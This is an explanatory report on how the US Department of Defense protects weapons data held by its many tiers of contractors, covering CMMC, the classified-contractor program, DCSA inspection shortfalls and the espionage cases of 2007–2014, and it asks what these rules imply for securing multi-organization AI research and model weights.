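# Securing the US defense industrial base's contractors, and what it implies for AI programs spread across many organizations

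## The Pentagon's contractors and the information they hold

The US defense industrial base is the network of companies, laboratories, university centers and government-owned plants that supply the American armed forces, either directly or through other suppliers. Its chief customer is the US Department of Defense, usually known as the Pentagon, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025. Suppliers keep large amounts of weapons data on their own computers, and the Pentagon has spent about two decades trying to stop foreign states from stealing it. The Pentagon began with voluntary cooperation, then added security terms to contracts, and later built a program to check whether contractors meet those terms. In July 2026 it suspended the step that would have made outside assessments routine.

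Nicastro (2024), in *The U.S. Defense Industrial Base*, a study for Congress, traces the term "defense industrial base" to the Korean War and the network it describes to the Second World War, when the government and private firms converted or built thousands of plants to make arms. After the Cold War the Pentagon encouraged its big suppliers to merge, and by the early 2000s, 51 had become 5. Those five (Lockheed Martin, RTX, General Dynamics, Boeing and Northrop Grumman) now receive about a third of the Pentagon's domestic contract money in a typical year.

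### Primes, subcontractors and tiers

For a weapons program, the government usually contracts with one company, called the prime contractor or prime. The prime assembles the finished weapon but makes only part of it. It buys the rest from subcontractors, which buy from subcontractors of their own, and each step down from the prime is a tier. The prime on a fighter might buy landing gear from a major subcontractor, which buys forgings from a smaller firm, which buys steel from a mill. In a May commentary, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) pointed out that every prime depends on thousands of companies in the second tier and below.

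The F-35 fighter has approximately 40,000 parts, according to *Defense Industrial Base* (2025), a report by GAO, which audits the executive branch for Congress. The Pentagon spent five years trying to find out where the parts come from. By April 2025 its officials had the country of origin of first- and second-tier suppliers for 30,000 of them. For the firms further down, which supply components and raw materials, they estimated that they had it for fewer than one in ten. It was Lockheed Martin, the prime contractor, that discovered Chinese magnets in some F-35s.

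This ignorance has a legal cause. The government has a contract only with the prime. Lawyers call the relationship between the parties to a contract privity, and without it the Pentagon generally has no contractual right to demand anything of a supplier. The arrangement suits the Pentagon in many ways, since it can hold one company answerable for the whole aircraft and leave that company to choose and manage the others. But the Pentagon cannot give orders to a third-tier machine shop, and it may not know that the shop exists. The Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2025), the September 2025 rule that wrote the certification program into contracts, gives the lack of privity as the reason the Pentagon does not track subcontractors.

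Asking suppliers to volunteer information does not work very well either. GAO describes how the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys the military's supplies, approached 63 suppliers to map the supply chains behind three classes of goods. Twenty-two declined or never answered, four were still deciding, and only five had sent complete responses. Some of those that declined pointed out that no contract required them to help. The agency was asking where parts came from, but questions about how suppliers guard their networks face the same obstacle.

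The Pentagon can reach subcontractors through flow-down terms, which oblige a contractor to put the same terms into its subcontracts. The Pentagon writes a security requirement into its contract with the aircraft maker, along with a duty to pass the requirement on. The aircraft maker writes both into its contract with the landing gear company, which writes both into its contract with the forge. The forge then owes the landing gear company a duty that matches the one the aircraft maker owes the government, and the Pentagon does not have to identify the forge first.

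The weak point is that each company has to police the one below it. Under the 2025 rule, a contractor must confirm that a subcontractor has the right security status before awarding the subcontract. Several companies asked the Pentagon for a way to look up that status in its supplier database, but officials replied that they had no such tool. A company can see only its own record, though a subcontractor may choose to send the prime a screenshot of its entry.

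A subcontractor that never puts protected information on its own systems needs no certification, so a prime can keep a small supplier exempt by not sending it that information or by having it work on the prime's computers. Officials let the prime decide how much a subcontractor needs to see.

### Three kinds of information

A contractor's security obligations depend on the information it holds. The least sensitive protected category is federal contract information, or FCI. It covers non-public information that the government provides, or that a contractor generates for the government, under a contract to develop or deliver a product or service. A contractor's progress report to the program office would normally qualify. FCI excludes anything on a public website and the simple details needed to process a payment.

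A contractor that holds FCI must apply 15 basic safeguards to the computer systems that contain it. The requirement is in a clause of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for purchases across the government. The clause was numbered 52.204-21 for years, but in new solicitations since February 2026 it is 52.240-93. The 15 safeguards are the same, according to the law-firm blog MSLaw. Old contracts keep the old number, so both will be in use for a while.

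Controlled unclassified information, or CUI, is more sensitive. It is information that the government, or someone acting on its behalf, creates or possesses and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect. In defense contracting, the typical example is an engineering drawing of a military part. A document that no such law or policy covers is not CUI, even if a leak would do serious damage. Information that a company creates purely for its own purposes is not CUI either, even if a rival would pay a lot for it.

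The Pentagon protects CUI through clause 252.204-7012 of its supplement to the federal procurement rules, usually called the DFARS 7012 clause. It requires contractors to protect CUI to a federal standard called NIST SP 800-171, report cyber incidents, and pass these duties on to subcontractors. Revision 2 of the standard, the enforced version, has 110 requirements, compared with 15 for FCI.

Classified information is information that the government has formally determined would harm national security if it got out, such as how visible a stealth aircraft is to a particular radar. A separate and older set of rules, the National Industrial Security Program (NISP), governs it. Under the NISP, the government clears and inspects a company before the company may hold any classified material. Nicastro cites a Pentagon count of about 12,500 cleared contractor facilities.

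*FAR Overhaul* puts the rules for classified information and the basic safeguards for FCI in a single subpart of the revised federal rulebook, while the DFARS 7012 clause stays in the Pentagon's supplement. The certification program applies only to contractors' unclassified systems and does not change the NISP's requirements. A large prime will have all three kinds of information in different parts of the company, under different rules and usually on different networks, while a small machine shop may have only one drawing.

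### How many contractors there are

The Pentagon's most detailed estimate comes from the same September 2025 rule. The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program checks that contractors meet the standards they promise to meet, and the Level each contractor needs depends on how sensitive its information is. Officials estimated how many entities would need each Level from the rollout's fourth year, which starts in November 2028.

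| CMMC Level | Who assesses the contractor | Entities expected | Of which small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | The contractor itself | 209,540 | 142,487 |
| Level 2, self-assessed | The contractor itself | 6,759 | 4,596 |
| Level 2, certified | A private outside assessor | 118,289 | 80,436 |
| Level 3 | Government assessors | 3,380 | 2,298 |
| Total | | 337,968 | 229,818 |

Small entities make up 68% of the total. These figures are expectations, and the 118,289 figure in particular now looks doubtful because a Department of War (2026) memo cites the July 13, 2026 suspension of the move to the program's second phase.

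The six-digit total is also less certain than it looks. Officials started from an actual count, the 32,756 entities that on average won Pentagon awards above a minimum size in each of the fiscal years 2022 to 2024. They subtracted 4,592, assuming that a quarter of the firms with purely commercial contracts sold only off-the-shelf goods, which the rule exempts. They doubled the remaining 28,164 to 56,328, assuming two bidders for every contract, and then multiplied by six, assuming that each bidder brings five subcontractors.

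Less than a tenth of the total rests on records. A forge that supplies four bidders counts four times, which inflates the total. Five subcontractors per bid is surely far too few for a fighter jet and probably too many for a contract to mow a base's lawns. The table's small-business share is 68% at every Level, so officials evidently applied one ratio throughout, and we can't tell from the table whether small firms cluster at the easier Levels.

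Other counts are lower. The Pentagon told GAO that it relies on over 200,000 suppliers, and Nicastro cites a trade association's figure of 59,678 companies in 2021. The counts probably differ in what they include, and the evidence supports little more precision than "a few hundred thousand, mostly small." Even so, any rule that flows down to every tier applies mainly to firms with few or no security staff.

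### An AI program with many performers

In a different sort of project, a government agency might fund a dozen or more organizations, called performers, to advance some area of artificial intelligence. A large AI company trains the models. University groups work on new training methods and publish some of them. A national laboratory contributes computing power and scientific problems to test the models on. A few start-ups build datasets, testing tools or specialized software. The performers exchange code, results and sometimes the models themselves, and many of their researchers also work on other projects for other sponsors.

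The most valuable thing to pass between them may be a set of model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. The weights are stored as files, and anyone who copies the files can run the model without repeating the training.

Organizations like these already do some work for the Pentagon. Nicastro's survey of the industrial base includes Microsoft and IBM, which earn most of their money from civilian customers. It also includes ten federally funded research centers that the Pentagon sponsors, such as Lincoln Laboratory, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs. Venture-backed start-ups also work for the Pentagon, although they reportedly received less than 1% of its contract awards in fiscal year 2023.

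Some university work falls into the government's long-standing category of fundamental research, meaning research that scientists publish and share broadly. In the 2025 rule, officials accepted that such work cannot be FCI or CUI because it is already public. They added that a project that starts as fundamental research comes under CMMC once its data becomes CUI, and that other information a university handles under the same contract may count as FCI or CUI from the start.

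The agency also has a choice of legal instruments. With a procurement contract, the government buys goods or services for its own use, such as aircraft. With a grant, it funds a public purpose, such as advancing a science, and mostly stays out of the work. A cooperative agreement serves the same kind of purpose, but the agency expects to be substantially involved in the work. Congress has authorized certain agencies, including the Pentagon, to use a fourth instrument, the "other transaction" agreement, for research and prototypes. These agreements are largely free of the standard purchasing rules, and the two sides negotiate most of the terms, including security.

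A single program can use all four types of agreement, with a contract for the company, grants for the universities and other transactions for the start-ups. It may have no prime contractor, because the agency can sign with every performer directly. The CMMC clause, by contrast, goes into contracts and the orders under them.

Foreign intelligence services that targeted aircraft designs have good reason to target AI research too. The Pentagon has more experience than anyone in protecting sensitive work that it has assigned to thousands of separate organizations. Could its rules for CUI, or the older system for classified contracts, protect AI research spread across many companies, universities and laboratories?

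## How the government oversees contractors that hold classified information

The older system, the NISP, began in 1993, when an executive order replaced separate agency programs with a single one. Five bodies now share responsibility for it: the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The Pentagon does most of the oversight through the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which it formed in 2019 by merging three organizations. DCSA oversees contractors for the military and for 35 other agencies. It covers an estimated 90 to 95% of the government's classified contracts, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), an April audit of the program.

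The Pentagon issued the program's operating manual as a federal regulation, 32 CFR part 117, in December 2020. Under the current text, in eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), a "classified contract" can be a contract, license, grant or other agreement that requires access to classified information. A university with a classified grant therefore falls under the same regulation as an aircraft maker, whereas the CMMC clause would not apply to the university's grant. The NISP's rules also apply while companies are bidding, and they cover firms whose staff don't need classified information but could see or overhear it on the job.

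### Getting in

A company enters the program through a sponsor that has classified work for it. DCSA then decides whether the company is eligible and, if so, grants a facility clearance. Many newcomers struggle with the paperwork, and DCSA is drafting a handbook to reduce the number of sponsorship packages it rejects or sends back.

The decision depends partly on who owns and controls the company. DCSA treats a company as under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) if a foreign interest has the power, whether or not it uses it, to direct the company's affairs in a way that could expose classified information or harm the performance of a classified contract. That power can come from owning shares, from a commercial agreement, or from influence over the choice of a single board member.

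A company with a foreign stake can still be cleared to hold classified information, because the government wants foreign investment in the industrial base where security allows it. The company can sign an agreement that limits the owner's influence. A voting trust or proxy agreement transfers the owner's voting rights to other people, while a security control agreement or special security agreement leaves the owner a restricted role. A company under foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI) must also form a Government Security Committee, which ensures that the company has policies to protect classified and export-controlled information and that violations are investigated and reported.

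Contractors find the disclosure rules burdensome. Their representatives sit with officials on an advisory committee run by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that oversees NISP policy. At the committee's March meeting, the representatives argued that the updated disclosure form's question about agreements with foreign persons is so broad that companies spend months collecting details of irrelevant commercial deals, according to ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). They also asked for more than the current 30 days to report significant changes. Industry representatives told GAO that DCSA's database accepts only one change at a time, and that approval can take a year.

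The industry members also complained that DCSA evaluates universities' structure as if they were commercial companies. They asked for a process that fits how universities work, and wrote in their slides that DCSA is "aware" of the problem.

The company's key managers and any employee who will handle classified material also need clearances. Under the regulation, a person may have access only with a favorable eligibility decision, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the information, so a Top Secret clearance doesn't entitle its holder to see every Top Secret document.

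Clearing contractor personnel is slow. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, initial Top Secret clearances took about 240 to 290 days in most quarters, and Secret clearances about 140 to 170, according to DCSA figures that leave out the slowest tenth of cases. DCSA had recently worked through a large stock of background investigations, which moved the queue to the adjudicators who make the final decision. The adjudicators had a backlog of about 12,000 cases, three-quarters of them for Secret clearances.

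The director of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which reviews proposed denials, told the committee that 98% of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favorably. The screening may be lenient, or people who would fail may not apply for the jobs or be put forward by employers. The figure alone isn't enough to tell which, but it does mean that protection against a bad employee depends heavily on what happens after someone is cleared.

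### Working under a clearance

Each cleared company runs its own security program, which a facility security officer on its staff manages day to day. The officer can be a full-time professional with a department at a large prime contractor, or the owner at a small firm. GAO held 12 focus groups with DCSA's regional staff, and one participant recalled an owner serving as security officer who said that, as an engineer, they didn't have time for the work.

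Contractors learn what is classified mainly from a form, the DD 254, in which the contracting agency gives the security classification guidance for the work. A prime contractor that brings in a cleared subcontractor passes the guidance down with its own DD 254. This resembles flow-down, except that each recipient already has a facility clearance, so the government knows who it is. The Pentagon has an online system for the forms, but contractors complain that only some of the military services use it.

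DCSA must also approve any computer system that will store or process classified information. The contractor submits a package documenting its security controls, and a DCSA specialist reviews it. In March DCSA counted about 4,550 approved systems in industry. Its reviews took 64 days on average, within the 90-day limit.

Secure rooms are a bigger bottleneck. Industry members reported waits of 12 to 18 months for accreditation, which they blamed on a backlog at a single accrediting organization. Since January, however, contractors have been able to approve their own open storage areas by following DCSA's procedures. A pilot program under the 2025 defense authorization act also lets small contractors and universities do Secret and Top Secret work on a service provider's systems instead of building their own facilities.

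None of this stops a cleared employee who decides to steal. For that the NISP relies on need-to-know, on reports of suspicious behavior, on automated checks of cleared people's records, and on the insider threat program that every cleared contractor must run. These programs seem to be the weak part. In half of GAO's focus groups, DCSA staff reported that many contractors weren't implementing them effectively. Some had the documents and no plan for using them. One participant had asked a five-person company about its program and got the reply, "Well, we look at each other and that's it." (For five people, that may not be such a bad program.)

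Contractors also sometimes fail to apply need-to-know. At the end of September 2025, 162 of the 1,032 security weaknesses that DCSA had found and contractors had not yet fixed concerned decisions about access to classified information. This category includes failures to establish that an employee needs the information and to keep accurate records of who has access.

The government and the employer can also hold different information about the same person. By March, a policy on sharing insider threat information about contractors' employees had been in development for over three years and was awaiting signature by the Director of National Intelligence. DCSA has opened a portal where cleared people can report incidents themselves. One participant at the March meeting objected that the portal's guidance removes security officers from the process, while the regulation still requires companies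 to report adverse information that they may now never receive. DCSA hadn't answered the objection by the time ISOO certified the minutes.

### Security reviews and loss of clearance

DCSA checks compliance mainly through security reviews. Pentagon guidance sets a baseline of one review every 12 months for a facility that holds classified material on site or operates under a FOCI agreement, and one every 18 months for other facilities. DCSA can speed up or defer a review based on risk. A single inspector can review a small facility with no classified material in a day, while a large one may need a team that includes computer specialists.

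At the end, the inspectors rate the facility superior, commendable, satisfactory, marginal or unsatisfactory. A facility rated satisfactory or better must explain by letter how it is dealing with any weaknesses. A marginal rating leads to a follow-up review within 120 days, and an unsatisfactory rating to one within 30. An inspector can nominate a facility for DCSA's annual award only after it has earned at least two superior ratings in a row. In June 2025, the award went to 15 of about 12,500 facilities.

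If a contractor can no longer adequately protect classified information, DCSA can invalidate its facility clearance. The company then can't receive new classified contracts or material until it corrects the problem. If it can't or won't do so, or has repeatedly shown itself unwilling to protect the information, DCSA can revoke the clearance. Revocation is a serious threat to a firm that depends on classified work, and DCSA doesn't have to prove a breach of contract in court first.

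### The record

GAO's audit gives the reviews, money and staff for five years:

| Fiscal year | Security reviews | Spending ($ millions) | Industrial security staff | Of which in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 49 | 109.4 | 400 | 319 |
| 2022 | 2,775 | 103.7 | 412 | 310 |
| 2023 | 3,618 | 102.8 | 394 | 294 |
| 2024 | 4,692 | 139.0 | 403 | 293 |
| 2025 | 4,634 | 163.2 | 479 | 329 |

The pandemic explains the tiny figure for 2021, when DCSA monitored contractors remotely, and it also held down the figure for 2022. The later years are more troubling. In fiscal year 2023, DCSA oversaw 12,519 contractor facilities, of which 9,611 were due a review. It completed 3,618 reviews, or 38% (GAO's summary of the audit says less than 40%). If the number due has stayed about the same, the 2025 total would be roughly 48% of it, and DCSA would still be missing more than half of its reviews.

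DCSA officials told GAO that for every year a review is late, they find 1.5 to 2.5 times as many weaknesses. The estimate calls for some caution because DCSA wants more inspectors, but it is at least plausible, and field staff in 10 of the 12 focus groups agreed that long gaps between reviews raise the risk.

DCSA documented 815 security violations in fiscal year 2025, meaning breaches of the rules that could reasonably lead to the loss or compromise of classified information. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Identifies Shortfalls in DCSA Industrial Data Security Oversight*, nearly 60% were data spills, in which classified information turned up on an unclassified system. By September, DCSA and the contractors had closed 576 of the 815 violations, after an average of 67 days.

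Contractors reported most of the 815 violations themselves, so the number depends on how often they notice and admit mistakes. It doesn't measure how much information leaks. An employee secretly copying files for a foreign service wouldn't appear in it until someone caught him.

The Pentagon has known about the shortage of inspectors since at least June 2023, when DCSA's director reported that the agency had the resources to oversee only 25 to 30% of the cleared industrial base and asked for more. The option he recommended would have added 436 people, more than doubling the industrial security staff. By September 2025, the Under Secretary's office that supervises DCSA had adopted none of the options. Its officials told GAO that the request wasn't linked clearly enough to policy requirements and that they lacked the data to act on it.

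The staff grew by 76 people in 2025, but 42 of them went to headquarters, partly to vet foreign ownership under a law that also covers contracts involving no classified information. The field staff, who carry out most of the inspections, grew by only 3% between 2021 and 2025.

In 2019 DCSA set up a remote oversight center, its main attempt to manage with the staff it has. The center oversees about 5,000 facilities, 40% of the total, that hold no classified material on site and have no FOCI. Their employees see classified information at government sites or at other contractors. In theory this frees the regional inspectors for harder cases. In June 2025 the center had 11 civil servants and 47 contract staff, and participants in all 12 focus groups criticized it. One inspector told GAO that "every one of them is a mess," referring to facilities that had come back from the center.

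The inspectors also have a stake in this, since the center took over part of their work, and they mostly see its failures. But DCSA hasn't comprehensively assessed whether the center reduces risk, and it still plans to increase remote reviews from 100 in fiscal year 2025 to between 800 and 1,200 in 2026, with help from eight people on loan from the regions. Participants in eight focus groups told GAO that on-site visits are critical for finding problems, and one said 90% of deviations are found that way.

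DCSA's computer system is slow and often down, can't show trends over time and has no "back" button. A replacement should be fully in place in fiscal year 2028, but GAO found that DCSA wrote the requirements without asking the inspectors, the military services or industry what they needed.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon decide openly how to address the staff shortage, and the Pentagon agreed. One option is to add inspectors. Officials are also considering longer intervals between reviews and a larger role for the military services. Longer intervals would improve the completion rate without any more visits, but they could still make sense for low-risk offices if inspectors spent the time saved on riskier ones.

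### How this differs from the rules for unclassified data

The biggest difference is that the government vets a company before giving it anything classified, whereas for controlled unclassified information (CUI) the Pentagon relied for years on the contractor's promise to meet the standard. Even under the certification program, the Pentagon estimated that about 64% of entities would assess themselves.

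Cleared contractors also get help from counterintelligence agents, who work in DCSA's regional offices along with the inspectors. The contractors report suspicious contacts to DCSA, which in 2023 identified and reviewed thousands of incidents that probably involved foreign attempts to obtain classified information and technology from industry. Electronics, software, and command and communications systems accounted for 36% of the suspicious contact reports. An inspector who knows what foreign services are after can warn the company. Staff in six of the focus groups thought that regular contact between reviews reduced risk. These measures don't secure contractors' unclassified networks, where several of the worst thefts took place.

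The government pays for the inspectors and for most personnel vetting. DCSA spends $1.2 billion to $1.3 billion a year on vetting across government and industry. Contractors pay for security staff, secure rooms and approved computers on their own premises. At the March meeting, they warned that a new tool for judging the risk of electronic eavesdropping was on course to rate every situation "high risk," which would force them to make expensive refits.

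The government can afford to inspect cleared facilities because there are so few of them. DCSA's industrial security spending in 2025 was about $13,000 for each of the 12,500 facilities, excluding personnel vetting. At the same cost per facility, government oversight of the roughly 118,000 entities expected to need outside certification for CUI would cost about $1.5 billion a year. This estimate is crude, since a machine shop with a few controlled drawings needs less attention than a missile plant. But $13,000 per facility hasn't been enough for DCSA to complete even half of its required reviews.

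## Thefts from contractors while protection was voluntary, 2007 to 2014

Before 2013, no general Pentagon contract rule required contractors to secure the company networks where they kept unclassified drawings and engineering data. From 2007, some companies and the Pentagon exchanged warnings about hackers under a voluntary program. In the same years, foreign spies copied large amounts of weapons data from contractors.

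### The F-35 and Lockheed Martin

In April 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that intruders had copied several terabytes of data on the design and electronics of the F-35, which the Air Force was still testing. They had entered through the networks of two or three contractors that were helping to build the plane, apparently as early as 2007. According to Scientific American's *Unknown hackers steal details on U.S. Joint Strike Fighter project*, which summarized the Journal's story, the intruders took a lot of data on in-flight maintenance diagnostics. They couldn't reach the most sensitive files, on flight controls and sensors, because those were on computers with no internet connection.

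The Journal's sources, all unnamed, were current and former officials and other people briefed on the matter. The intruders had encrypted the data while copying it, so investigators didn't know exactly what was taken. They could presumably still measure how much, which would explain the figure in terabytes. The Christian Science Monitor's *Did hackers break into a top-secret USAF program?* reported that on the day of the story a Pentagon spokesman, Bryan Whitman, told reporters he was "not aware of any specific concerns" and declined to address the allegations, without denying them. The culprit was also unknown. Dorothy Denning of the Naval Postgraduate School pointed out that even if the trail led to China, someone might have hijacked Chinese computers to shift the blame.

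By 2011 officials had acknowledged the F-35 breach but maintained that the hackers had obtained no classified information, according to *Lockheed attack highlights rise in cyber espionage* (Cutter and Baldor, Associated Press, 2011). Thieves took F-35 data again in 2016, from a contractor in Australia.

Cutter and Baldor were writing about a new attack, in which hackers targeted Lockheed Martin itself on May 21, 2011. The company called the attack "significant and tenacious" but said that it had noticed almost immediately and that no program data or customers' or employees' personal data had been compromised. Neither Lockheed nor the government would say how the attackers had operated or where they came from.

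Two months earlier, the security company RSA had admitted to a break-in on its network. RSA makes small devices that display constantly changing numbers, which employees type in as a second password when they log in to a company's network. Anyone who stole the secrets used to generate those numbers might be able to impersonate an employee. Cutter and Baldor reported the two events without linking them, though the timing raises the suspicion that the RSA theft helped the attackers at Lockheed.

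Whatever happened at Lockheed, a contractor that relies on such devices depends on the security of the firm that makes them. That firm may sell to many kinds of customers and hold no weapons data. If so, a duty to protect weapons data that passes from prime contractors to subcontractors would not apply to it.

### Wider losses

In an early 2013 report on cyber threats, the Defense Science Board, a group of experts that advises the Pentagon, found that the Pentagon and its contractors had suffered "staggering losses of system design information," according to IEEE Spectrum's *What U.S. Defense System Details Have Hackers Accessed?* The public version didn't name the systems, but a confidential version did. In May the Washington Post obtained the list and described it in an article that the Sun Journal also carried.

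The list had more than two dozen major weapons systems, including the Patriot PAC-3, THAAD and Aegis missile defense systems, the F/A-18 and F-35 fighters, the V-22 Osprey, the Black Hawk helicopter and the Littoral Combat Ship. The board also listed compromised technologies, such as drone video and electronic warfare.

The board didn't record how much of each design the hackers had taken, when they took it, or whether it came from the government, a prime contractor or a subcontractor. A "compromised" system might have lost a few drawings or most of its design. The board didn't accuse China, but unnamed military and industry officials did, and a US official told ABC News that Chinese hackers had entered through the networks of private defense companies (Martinez, Meek and colleagues, 2013, *Major U.S. Weapons Compromised By Chinese Hackers, Report Warns*).

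Su Bin, a China-based businessman in the aviation industry, pleaded guilty in March 2016 to conspiring with two people in China to hack American defense contractors, including Boeing. The conspiracy lasted from October 2008 to March 2014. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors' Systems Sentenced* describes his partners as Chinese military officers.

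Su told the hackers which people, companies and technologies to target. Once inside a network, one of them emailed him lists of its files, and Su picked the ones to steal. He then translated some of the material into Chinese. The hackers could get in without him, but they needed someone who knew the industry to tell them what was worth taking. Su and his partners also wrote reports on the stolen technology, addressed to the general staff of the Chinese military. He received a 46-month sentence.

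The stolen data concerned the C-17 transport aircraft and what prosecutors called "certain fighter jets." The 2014 indictment identified these as the F-22 and F-35, according to SecurityWeek. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations says about 630,000 files were stolen from Boeing.

### What China gained

These cases show that hackers took data from contractors and, in Su's case, that Chinese officers were involved. It is less certain how much the data helped the Chinese military.

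The Post read the board's list to independent experts. Mark Stokes of the Project 2049 Institute, which studies Asian security, said that a better understanding of the THAAD or PAC-3 design would give China's ballistic missiles a better chance of getting past those defenses. Winslow Wheeler of the Project On Government Oversight thought that if the hackers had a missile's basic algorithms, its designers would have to start over from scratch. Neither could tell from the list whether the hackers had taken that kind of information.

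An unnamed senior military official claimed that China had saved 25 years of research and development, which sounds more like exasperation than an estimate. The Post also mentioned long-standing suspicions that F-35 data had helped China build its own version faster. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies attributed China's military progress to higher spending and purchases of advanced Russian weapons as well as espionage, and the effects of the three are hard to separate.

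In March 2013 the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, told senators that cyber theft was "almost certainly" allowing adversaries to close the technological gap with the American military. But in May the Pentagon's spokesman, George Little, called suggestions that intrusions had eroded the military's technological edge "incorrect." Clapper's statement is easier to believe, because Little had a reason to reassure people about the weapons and design data would be useful to any rival arms industry. It doesn't establish how much adversaries gained, though. Su's reports on the value of his files don't settle that either, because he admitted that he hoped to make money by selling the files.

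### The voluntary program

The Pentagon launched its voluntary program in September 2007 and was still running it as a pilot in May 2009 (Goldman, 2009, *DoD security outreach program will expand this year*). In May 2012, a regulation opened it to all eligible companies (Department of Defense, 2012, *Defense Industrial Base (DIB) Voluntary Cyber Security and Information Assurance (CS/IA) Activities*). Under it, the Pentagon gave members information about current threats, some of it classified, and advice on defending their networks. In return, members agreed to report incidents involving defense information to the Pentagon's Defense Cyber Crime Center within 72 hours. Analysts there studied the intrusion and could warn other members without identifying the victim. If the company and the Pentagon both agreed, they could then conduct a forensic investigation and assess what the loss meant for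 the weapon.

Members didn't have to act on the advice or change their networks, and they could leave at any time. Membership gave them no advantage in competing for contracts.

Many suppliers couldn't have joined even if they had wanted to, because a company needed a facility clearance, approved storage for at least Secret information and an account for handling the government's encryption equipment. Some members of the public objected that this was too restrictive. The Department of Defense kept the conditions in the final rule, published under the same title in October 2013, because members had to be able to protect the threat information. That concern was reasonable, but the conditions excluded any machine shop that had a controlled drawing and no clearance.

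The Pentagon expected its voluntary program for sharing cyber threat information to have 750 participants within three years of the 2012 rule, but it had 98 in December 2013. Nextgov's *Increased trust boosts Pentagon-industry info sharing* (2014) reported that some 2,650 contractors were sharing information. That was apparently the number eligible to join, since the Department of Defense's *DoD-Defense Industrial Base (DIB) Cybersecurity (CS) Activities Point of Contact Information Collection* gives 2,650 as the earlier size of the eligible population. If so, fewer than 4% of eligible companies had joined by December 2013. Membership reached 176 by September 2016, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Firms Flocking to DoD Cyber Threat Information Sharing Program* (2016).

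In May 2011, the Pentagon also began a more ambitious pilot with about 20 member contractors. The National Security Agency (NSA) gave their internet providers signatures, patterns that identify malicious code, to screen the contractors' traffic. William Lynn, the deputy defense secretary, said the pilot had already stopped hundreds of attempted intrusions, Infosecurity Magazine reported.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, whom the Pentagon hired to study the pilot, were less impressed. In the early stages the signatures were "stale when deployed," according to the Benton Institute's *Cyber defense effort is mixed, study finds*. Nextgov's *DHS takes key role in DOD cybersecurity program* (2012) reported that only two of the 52 malicious incidents detected during the test were found through NSA data. The researchers still thought the service could particularly benefit companies with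 weaker defenses. Five of the 17 companies in the operational test and one of the internet providers withdrew, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon cyber-threat sharing program lost participants* (2012).

### Transportation Command's contractors

US Transportation Command relies mostly on contractors to move American troops and equipment around the world. Private airlines provide more than 90% of the military's capacity to move passengers, and the command has estimated that over 90% of deployment and distribution transactions run over unclassified systems. Hackers who broke into these contractors' networks could learn about troop movements and might be able to disrupt them in a war.

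In April 2013 the Senate Armed Services Committee began to investigate how much the command knew about intrusions into its contractors. Its findings are in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into Cyber Intrusions Affecting U.S. Transportation Command Contractors*, which it adopted in March 2014 and released in September in a partly redacted form. The committee counted about 50 intrusions or other cyber events over a year. At least 20 were successful intrusions by sophisticated attackers, and the government attributed all 20 to China. The command knew of two. (In the report's introduction, the number is one.)

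The total of 20 intrusions combines two counts. The committee asked 11 contractors about intrusions into their networks in the first half of 2013. Eight knew of none. The other three reported 32, one of them from slightly later, and the sophisticated attackers carried out 11 of these. The committee also gave the FBI a list of 79 contractors, and the FBI and Pentagon agencies knew of at least nine more such intrusions. Twenty is a minimum, because the committee questioned only a small group of contractors directly, and the eight that reported nothing may have missed intrusions.

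According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *SASC investigation finds Chinese intrusions into key defense contractors*, the Chinese military took documents, flight details and passwords for encrypted email from an airline in 2010, and in 2012 broke into several systems aboard a commercial ship under contract to US Transportation Command.

Since 2010 the command had gone beyond voluntary reporting by adding a clause to its contracts that required companies to report certain intrusions. More than 80 companies were subject to the clause by late 2012, but by August 2013 the command had received only two reports, both from companies that didn't believe they had to report. None of the contractors that discussed the clause with the committee read it as the command had intended. One thought it covered a single subcontractor's network, then found contract documents on several other networks,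 including its own.

The clause also covered only systems that held Pentagon data. Some airlines promise aircraft for a crisis but fly few or no military passengers in peacetime, so a foreign intelligence service could spend years in such an airline's network without triggering a report.

The voluntary program collected far more reports. Nine of the 79 contractors were members for at least part of the year, and seven of them reported 146 incidents, including ten successful intrusions into networks with Pentagon information. But the command learned of only one of the ten. The Defense Cyber Crime Center had promised to keep victims' names confidential where it could, because companies feared that disclosure would hurt them commercially. Other agencies could request a name if they justified the need, but the command never did. It couldn't tell from an anonymous report whether the victim was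 one of its contractors, and said this made it hard to know when to ask.

The system also depended on companies reporting promptly. One member reported its intrusions to the center four to nearly seven months after discovering them.

Better rules for companies wouldn't have fixed all of this. Air Force investigators and the Defense Security Service, which oversaw cleared contractors at the time, could have asked the FBI for permission to pass its findings to the command, but neither did. The command didn't tell the FBI which contractors it cared about until January 2014, when the inquiry was nearly over, and even then it sent a list of all 80 without marking the critical ones. FCW's *Transportation Command upbeat in cyber progress report* (2015) reported in July that the command's leaders had told the committee things were improving.

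### The move toward mandatory rules

In April 2014, Pentagon officials were still praising the voluntary program to contractors for building trust, while one of them lamented the "staggering losses" of design information. They didn't publicly call the program a failure, so their reasons for wanting more have to be inferred from what they told reporters and what they did.

Companies couldn't report intrusions they hadn't detected. "In many cases, they don't know they've been hacked until the FBI comes knocking," a senior military official told the Post in 2013. Attackers were also shifting to smaller firms. The Post reported that Chinese hackers had begun to focus on subcontractors after the 2011 pilot began, and a Lockheed official said the company now spent more time helping suppliers and partners deal with attacks than dealing with attacks on itself. (He also said Lockheed's own defenses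 were strong enough, a claim he had an interest in making.) Suppliers without clearances couldn't join the voluntary program, so it couldn't protect them as attackers made this shift.

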